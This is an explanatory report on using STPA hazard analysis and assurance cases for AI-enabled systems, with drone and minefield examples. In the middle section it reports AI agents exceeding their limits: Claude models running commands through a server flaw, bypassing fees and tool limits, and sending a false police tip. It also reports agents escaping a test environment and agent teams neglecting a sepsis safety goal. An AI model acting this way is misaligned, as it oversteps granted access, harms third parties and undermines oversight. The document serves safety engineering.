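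A new model can also make the safeguards out of date, since engineers tuned them to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues address this with two constraints. The safeguards must match the deployed model's abilities at all times. If they stop matching, the system must detect this and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. The second constraint lets operators respond on the day of an unexpected update, when a new analysis may be weeks away.

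New uses are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the harbour police start using the drone to look for swimmers in trouble, a missed detection can mean a drowning, and the analysis has to restart from the list of losses. Someone must also have the authority to end a new use. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks of AI companies include a named role with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to reduce it.

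Operators' habits also change. In the coding company, reviewers receive the agent's explanation together with its code, and Carlucci and colleagues expect this to lead even careful reviewers to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. They also describe a slower problem, in which the agent's own code gradually fills the tests and documents that people use to judge its later work. Both problems follow from how the work is structured, but nobody has yet measured them there. The harbour team can still avoid the second problem with little effort by never adding the detector's own outputs to its set of stored pictures with known answers.

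### Tying each assumption to a trigger

Leveson and Thomas's handbook covers this problem in a chapter on leading indicators, which analysts derive from the assumptions behind an STPA. For an AI-enabled system, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Go through the system model and write down what each constraint, time budget and fallback mode takes for granted. Store each assumption as an item linked to the entries that depend on it.
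2. Choose an indicator for each assumption, preferably one that doesn't rely on the component in question.
3. Before the system enters service, set the value that triggers a review, and name the person who must act on it.
4. Decide which restrictions apply between the trigger and the end of the review.
5. Set an expiry date for every assumption, including those that nobody can measure.

For the harbour drone, part of the list might look like this:

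| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | What to reanalyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector is wrong on about 5% of contacts | Checked errors, overall and for inflatables | CUSUM alarm | Loss scenarios that involve a missed boat |
| The network is the version the team tested | Verdicts on 300 stored pictures | Any changed verdict | Operating envelope, monitor thresholds and linked tests |
| The drone only patrols for boats | Mission logs | First task of another kind | Everything, starting with the losses |
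| The operator judges doubtful contacts independently | Planted wrong verdicts that the operator rejects | Fewer than 8 in 10 | The operator's unsafe control actions |
| The operator halts the drone within 6 seconds of an alarm | Time from alarm to action | More than 1 in 20 over the limit | Time budget and fallback modes |
| Extra permissions are temporary | Age of the oldest exception | 30 days | Limits on what each component can reach |

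Carlucci and colleagues propose indicators similar to the last two for AI companies, as well as the volume of agent-written code per reviewer. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor, because such figures could help an attacker.

Each trigger needs a low false-alarm rate. With 40 assumptions, each giving a false trigger in 1% of weeks, the team would face an unnecessary review in about one week in three and would soon stop taking the triggers seriously. At 0.1% each, this falls to about one week in 25. A first trigger could lead to a short check by one engineer, with a full reanalysis only if the change is real.

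A team can test some assumptions only in service, as the National Academies warned about novelty detectors. The first months of operation test these assumptions, so the system should have tighter limits during that period. Keeping the indicators in the system model also makes them easier to audit. A summary of SERC's September 2025 workshop on AI and systems engineering, written partly by Google's Gemini, recommends treating alerts, fallbacks and the means of disabling a model as traceable parts of the design.

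### Components whose actions nobody can list

The minefield estimator can output only a location, a verdict and a score. A general-purpose model acting as an agent can write programs, fill in forms and fetch web pages. If the agent has 20 tools and uses one at each step, a ten-step task has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible tool sequences, even without counting the different inputs it could give each tool. That is too many for an analyst to ask STPA's four questions about each one.

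Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of unintended action that such a list would miss. In the records Anthropic reviewed, its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

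According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there, and ran commands on the server to finish its calculations. In another case, a model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. While carrying out example tasks on random web pages, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing.

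The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did no further harm, but 72 days is longer than any time budget for detection in this field. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began looking through its records only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment.

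Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools to detect and block these behaviours. The tools blocked every reported case in the company's tests, as Search Engine Journal notes, but the company already knew about those cases. The report also gives no rate of such actions, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how often an agent would do something similar in a different system.

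### Teams of agents

Combining agents is another source of unexpected behaviour. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the rest discharged at $500 each, the average cost was at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

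In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the teams did worse by three points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models.

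Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain much of the sepsis result. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix a danger they noticed. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. That difference shrank to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fit the news task less well, and the researchers relied on another AI model to label the agents' behaviour.

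Reviews between agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. All the models came from one company, so a team using other models would have to repeat the test.

### Whether STPA extends to agents

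The sepsis result is a good argument that it does. An analyst who drew the team's control structure would find that no controller was responsible for the constraint "the finished program must catch nearly all cases". The remedy that worked was to add a controller and write the constraint down, as an analyst using STPA would have recommended. Carlucci and colleagues also report applying STPA to a coding agent with little adaptation.

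The analyst may not need to list every action if the system can enforce rules at the boundary where the agent uses its tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA in this way. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves a work meeting to make room for the user's medical appointment, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The analysis starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and turns each hazard into a rule about data or the order of actions, such as "private details must not reach anyone who is not attending". A program outside the agent then blocks some actions, requires others, permits the safe ones, and refers the rest to the user.

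The rules apply to whole classes of action, so they work even for sequences that nobody imagined. Doshi and colleagues checked them in a formal model, using a tool that searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The tool quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built a program to enforce the rules on a working agent.

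*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies a similar approach to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. It derives 29 principles from STPA and ties each one to a specific point in the tool's code that enforces it.

But the agent in each example has one narrow job. Doshi and colleagues chose theirs deliberately, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide range of tasks. Their rules also depend on accurate labels for each tool, such as "read-only". A rule requiring confirmation before the agent sends anything to an outside website would probably have stopped the false police tip. It might not have stopped the model at the university, which began by requesting files, an action a system would normally label as read-only. The server's flaw allowed those requests to run commands, and the agent's developers had no reason to know about the flaw.

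The sepsis experiment also shows a limitation of STPA. All five models worked in the same control structure, yet the gap between the team of agents and the single agent ranged from about one point to 59. The control structure diagram shows that nobody is responsible for the finished program, but neither the diagram nor tests of a single agent can show whether this will matter. Engineers who upgrade the model in such a system therefore have to retest the whole system on the task it performs.

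STPA can cover an agent only to the extent that the team can control what the agent reaches. In a closed system with a few well-understood tools, the team can treat each tool as a command and repeat the analysis whenever a tool is added. On the open internet, every website is an unmodelled part of the system. The list of losses is still useful there, but a table of unsafe control actions gives little assurance that the analysis is complete. In the harbour, therefore, a language model could propose patrol routes for an ordinary program to check, but it would have no web browser or direct link to the drone. Doshi and colleagues go further and accept that some high-stakes systems should have no agent at all.

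## Judging whether the work is good enough

A reviewer who did none of the work has to accept or reject it. The reviewer may work for the buyer, a regulator or a safety board. They receive a system model, several hundred table entries and a folder of test results, and don't have time to repeat the analysis.

### From a claim down to a test result

An assurance case is a structured argument that makes the review manageable by dividing a broad claim about the system into narrower claims, until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example. It requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim.

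The linked model already holds most of the material. A constraint becomes a claim, a loss scenario becomes a reason to doubt it, and a requirement and its test answer the doubt. One branch for the minefield might look like this, with invented results:

| Part of the argument | Content | Item in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claim | Troops enter only locations where the chance of a remaining mine is below the agreed limit | SC-1 |
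| Reason for doubt | The estimator reports mined ground as clear | Loss scenario |
| Narrower claim | The planner never marks a location safe on the estimator's verdict alone | R-1 |
| Evidence | Testers fed in 299 false "clear" verdicts, and the planner marked none of those locations safe | T-1 and its result |
| Conditions | Planner version 4.2, on all five terrains | Test record |

With no failures in 299 independent runs, the team can be 95% confident that the planner breaks this rule in fewer than 1% of such cases. If the planner is an ordinary program, an engineer can also read the rule in its code.

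The reviewer then has to check whether the broad claim would follow if every narrower claim were true. Here it would not, because the planner relies on the ground vehicle's report. If the vehicle's position is off by one location, the planner can satisfy R-1 and still send troops onto a mine. The case needs two more branches, one for the vehicle's position and one for its clearing tool. Reviewers can easily miss this gap because every test in the first branch has passed.

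Evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) matches the test schedule to how often the system changes. A static system needs one round of tests, a periodically updated one needs tests at fixed intervals, and one that learns in service needs almost continuous testing. If a supplier updates the estimator every night and the team tests it once a week, six out of seven versions enter service untested. Each test result therefore needs the version number of the system tested, so that the team can search for claims whose evidence comes from an older version.

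### Signs of weak work

A reviewer can start with the list of losses, which is quick to check. If the list would suit a satellite as well as a minefield, the team probably copied it from a template. "Death or injury" belongs on most lists, but a team that had talked to the troops would probably also have heard about the enemy learning their route. The reviewer can also ask who named each loss.

It is a bad sign if the control structure shows a learned component as a single box with one arrow labelled "mine locations". The planner receives a classification that may be wrong, with a confidence score that may be too high, based on data that may be out of date. A team that leaves these problems out of the diagram has probably also missed the scenarios in which they mislead the planner. The reviewer should also check that the control structure includes the training loop and the supplier.

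Some mitigations only name an activity:

| Weak entry | What is missing | A version the reviewer could accept |
|---|---|---|
| "Retrain the estimator" | Protection until the new version arrives | The planner treats all verdicts in swamps as "unknown" until a retrained version passes its tests |
| "Operator monitors the estimator" | A signal, a time limit and an action | An alarm sounds within 5 seconds; if the operator has not responded 6 seconds later, the system halts the troops |

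A query of the model will find every scenario that has no test. Some scenarios may lack a test for a good reason, and Lanus and colleagues also ask when testing is the wrong tool. For example, inspecting the design is a better way to confirm that the estimator has no link to the radio. The model should include the reason, because a blank entry suggests that nobody considered the question.

The reviewer can also pick 20 scenarios at random and trace each one from its loss to its test result. If one chain in ten is broken, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one broken chain. Open questions, rejected entries with reasons, and risks that a named person has accepted are reassuring signs. If an analysis of a complicated system contains none of these, someone has probably edited out the difficulties.

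### Whether another team would find the same hazards

A hazard analysis is repeatable if different analysts reach the same results on the same system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective. Every later step depends on the control structure, so a difference there can change the whole analysis. To address this, the paper gives analysts explicit steps for deriving the structure and a minimum set of unsafe control actions and causes to consider.

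The available evidence on consistency is not very reassuring. When the same analysts applied STPA twice, their results were only weakly to moderately consistent, and two other systems-based methods did no better. Results from two different teams might well differ more. In Walsh and colleagues' wargame, the teams mostly agreed about hazards but agreed much less about attacks.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, tries to make the last step more consistent by dividing loss scenarios into four classes. For UCA-2, in which the planner declares a mined road clear, they would be:

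1. The planner receives correct information about the mine but declares the road clear anyway.
2. The planner receives wrong or missing information.
3. The planner makes no declaration, but the operator receives one, perhaps an old message that arrived late.
4. No declaration arrives, but the troops advance as if it had.

This makes it simple for the reviewer to check that every unsafe control action has an entry in each class or a reason why the class doesn't apply. Thomas, who co-developed STPA and so is not a neutral judge, lists more than a dozen applications and reports that each uncovered important scenarios that earlier work had missed. He also reports better consistency between analysts, but gives no figure, and acknowledges that the process takes longer to teach.

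For an important system, the reviewer could have a second team draw the control structure from the same documents before anyone fills in the tables. Adding a missing controller takes much less work at that stage.

### Hours and scenario counts

The effort varies widely. The students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment spent about two hours on a small system, while Kim describes an STPA of a US missile defence system that took two people three months. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months, even though the system had already been through standard hazard analysis.

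A team can roughly estimate how long it will take to discuss causes from the number of unsafe control actions. In one of Thomas's examples, experts needed less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for one scenario class of one unsafe control action. At that rate, all four classes would take about an hour, so the minefield's 48 unsafe control actions would take 48 hours, and the 317 in the air-taxi study between London Heliport and Silverstone would take eight working weeks. These figures cover only the discussion, and several experts may have to attend.

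The number of entries also depends on how analysts count them. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) uses this formula:

N = 4 × (A + CA + SCA)

Here S, C and A are the numbers of sensors, controllers and actuators. With three sensors, one controller and three actuators, the formula gives 60 unsafe control actions. Doubling all three numbers gives 360, six times as many, because the formula counts every path through the system separately. In the handbook's method, the analyst asks four questions about each command, so the table for a controller with one command for each of the three actuators would have 12 cells. A cell can hold several entries if the command is unsafe in more than one context. A long table is therefore poor evidence of a thorough analysis.

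Linked models should reduce the clerical work, but Akar and colleagues note that there is still little evidence on how well combined safety and security analysis scales to models with thousands of components.

### Language models as drafters

Language models can draft these tables in minutes, so reviewers should expect AI-written entries. Early results were poor. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the hazards of a generic satellite. ChatGPT kept listing component malfunctions instead of states of the whole satellite. It took two hours and 22 prompts to produce two acceptable hazards, about ten times as long as a person would take. Thomas warned that most of the wrong answers would look reasonable to someone without STPA training.

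In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own. Neither model applied systems thinking or built properly on its earlier answers.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o the control diagram, losses and hazards for an aircraft braking system. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. But 22 of those scenarios concerned hazards from other systems that the researchers had included in the prompt, such as a satellite communication error that prevents scientific data collection. Without those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were useful. The judges' acceptance of irrelevant scenarios is at least as worrying as the model's mistake in producing them.

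Software can prevent some omissions. In the tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, an ordinary program creates a blank entry for each command and each type of unsafe control action. The language model must then fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This works only for controllers in the control structure, which the model also drafts, so if the model leaves out the maintenance laptop, the program won't create entries for it.

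The tool can also compare analyses by different models. Its first version reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same things. A later version matched items by shared words, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. Anyone who claims that two analyses agree should therefore explain how they measured agreement.

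The best current models are much stronger than ChatGPT in 2024 or GPT-4o, so these error rates are probably out of date. But a better draft could make people check less carefully. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an engineer who starts from an AI draft tends to think within its categories, spend most of the time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers may also allow less time because the draft arrived so quickly, and in Siddique's model these four effects multiply.

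Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and an AI finds 50%, independently of each other. If each of the four effects leaves the engineer with 80% of their ability to find what the AI missed, together they leave 41%. The engineer and AI then find 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.41, or about 64%, which is less than the engineer would have found alone. If they worked separately and combined their lists, they would find 85%.

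The percentages in this example are invented, and Siddique's framework is a theory that still needs testing on safety teams. But the engineers should take the easy precaution it suggests and write their own list before asking the AI model what they missed. A reviewer can check the order from the dates in the system model.

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, similarly find that language models can be a great help in safety-critical engineering but are a significant risk without safeguards. They warn against both rejecting the tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

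### The missing probabilities

A common objection to STPA is that it doesn't estimate likelihoods. This matters when a team has to choose between two protections. It can also be a problem for approval, because the National Academies' outline of a functional safety assessment includes evaluating each hazard's likelihood as well as its consequences.

STPA's defenders reply that such numbers can be precise but irrelevant. Thomas imagines a safety file for the Mars Polar Lander which calculates that three touchdown sensors would have to fail together for the software to detect a touchdown wrongly, with a probability of one in a billion. The figure might be correct, but nobody could tell from it that the software lacked a requirement to ignore false signals during descent. Thomas says the real safety assessment, which relied on failure-based methods, overlooked this omission.

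This reply works well when the danger is a design mistake, but it is weaker for learned components. Nobody can give a meaningful probability that a requirement is missing, but a team can measure how often a detector misses boats in fog. It makes sense to use STPA to find the scenarios and then add numbers where good data exist.

For example, records might show that the clearing tool jams unnoticed on one crossing in 500 and that the vehicle's position is off by one location on one in 2,000. Together these faults would affect about one crossing in 400, and jams would account for 80% of the affected crossings. That is a strong argument for buying a sensor for the tool first. But the planner might also discard a report during a recalculation, and nobody has a figure for that. Deliberate attacks have no stable frequency to add either. One in 400 is therefore a minimum, and a reviewer should reject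 a case that presents it as the total.

Other attempts to combine STPA with risk analysis use scores. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from Finland's VTT, includes the risk priority number, which engineers usually calculate by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. This number is convenient but can mislead, because a rare death scored 10 × 2 × 3 gets 60, the same as a common delay scored 3 × 5 × 4. The reviewer should therefore look at severity separately.

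Beling and McDermott suggest using STPA-Sec for only part of the risk calculation. In the US Defense Department's process for setting cyber survivability requirements, an STPA-Sec assessment of mission losses would help to choose the impact level. This suits STPA better than the full calculation, because STPA describes consequences in detail without requiring invented probabilities.

### Harel's proposed extension

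In *STPD*, published in INCOSE's June 2026 issue, Harel (2026) objects instead that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. In his view, this no longer holds for systems whose AI components and working conditions keep changing. His proposed extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), adds checks that the system makes while running.

Designers first define a limited set of operating scenarios, each specifying the mode every part should be in. The system records which scenario is active and checks that all parts match it. If they don't, it suspends normal operation until they do. If no scenario fits the situation, it allows only cautious actions.

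In the minefield, the ground vehicle might switch to a withdrawal mode in which it drives without clearing mines. If the troops' display still shows normal mode, they could follow the vehicle onto mined ground, even though each machine is behaving correctly for its own mode. Four parts with five modes each have 625 possible combinations of modes. If all the parts must be in the same mode, only five combinations are allowed, and a simple check can catch the other 620.

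This is a useful check, but STPA can already describe the problem as two controllers with conflicting process models. Harel supports his case by reinterpreting known accidents, including the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, but a mismatch is much easier to find when the outcome is already known. He also acknowledges that STPD makes the analysis substantially more complex.

A learned estimator can also be in the correct mode and still be wrong about the ground, so the team would still need monitors for its errors. A reviewer doesn't have to insist on STPA, but should ask what the system does when two parts are in different modes.

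### What official guidance asks for

Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook recommends involving testers early, using formal methods alongside physical tests, and writing requirements that a practical test programme can check. It also lists model-based systems engineering as a foundation of the department's new approach to testing. It includes a taxonomy for analysing AI hazards, but STPA does not appear in its main section headings. Later editions will cover safety engineering more fully.

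The National Academies' report is similarly broad, with steps from hazard analysis to certification. Its list of basic tools includes failure mode and effects analysis but not STPA. A team could use STPA for the hazard analysis but would still need to assess risk, verify the design and monitor the system in service.

Automotive standards refer to STPA more directly, though not consistently. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, requires engineers to identify hazards systematically. The note quoted by Raeisdanaei and colleagues lists FMEA and HAZOP as suitable methods. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when fog limits what a camera can detect, and includes guidance on applying STPA. SAE International's J3187 is a recommended practice for STPA in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument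 but does not require STPA.

SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning focuses on evidence about data, training and the operating envelope, and does not require STPA. A team that uses STPA will therefore have to show an aviation reviewer how its results meet the requirements of the established safety process.

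Regulators can learn to use STPA. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who tried it found flaws in instrumentation and control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff judged STPA a suitable complement to existing reviews.

### The FLRAA pilot

General guidance doesn't specify exactly what a contractor should deliver. In SERC's pilot on the US Army's Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft (FLRAA), contractors worked from the government's system model. Afterwards, Beling and McDermott recommended also giving contractors more detailed process guidance.

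The Defense Department's cyber survivability attributes were also too general to use directly. Beling and McDermott argue that engineers need lower-level requirements they can measure during development, and that contracts must require contractors to write them. For example, "the system must recover from an attack" gives a reviewer little to check, but engineers can test "the planner must change every unconfirmed verdict to 'unknown' within 10 seconds of an alarm" and include it in the assurance case.

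The published account of the pilot doesn't show how much the extra guidance would improve an analysis or what it would cost. It still makes sense to put the reviewer's criteria in the contract. These could include a list of required links, the queries that must return no gaps, and one complete branch of the assurance case as an early sample. If the sample is poor, the contractor can correct the approach before filling in hundreds of entries.
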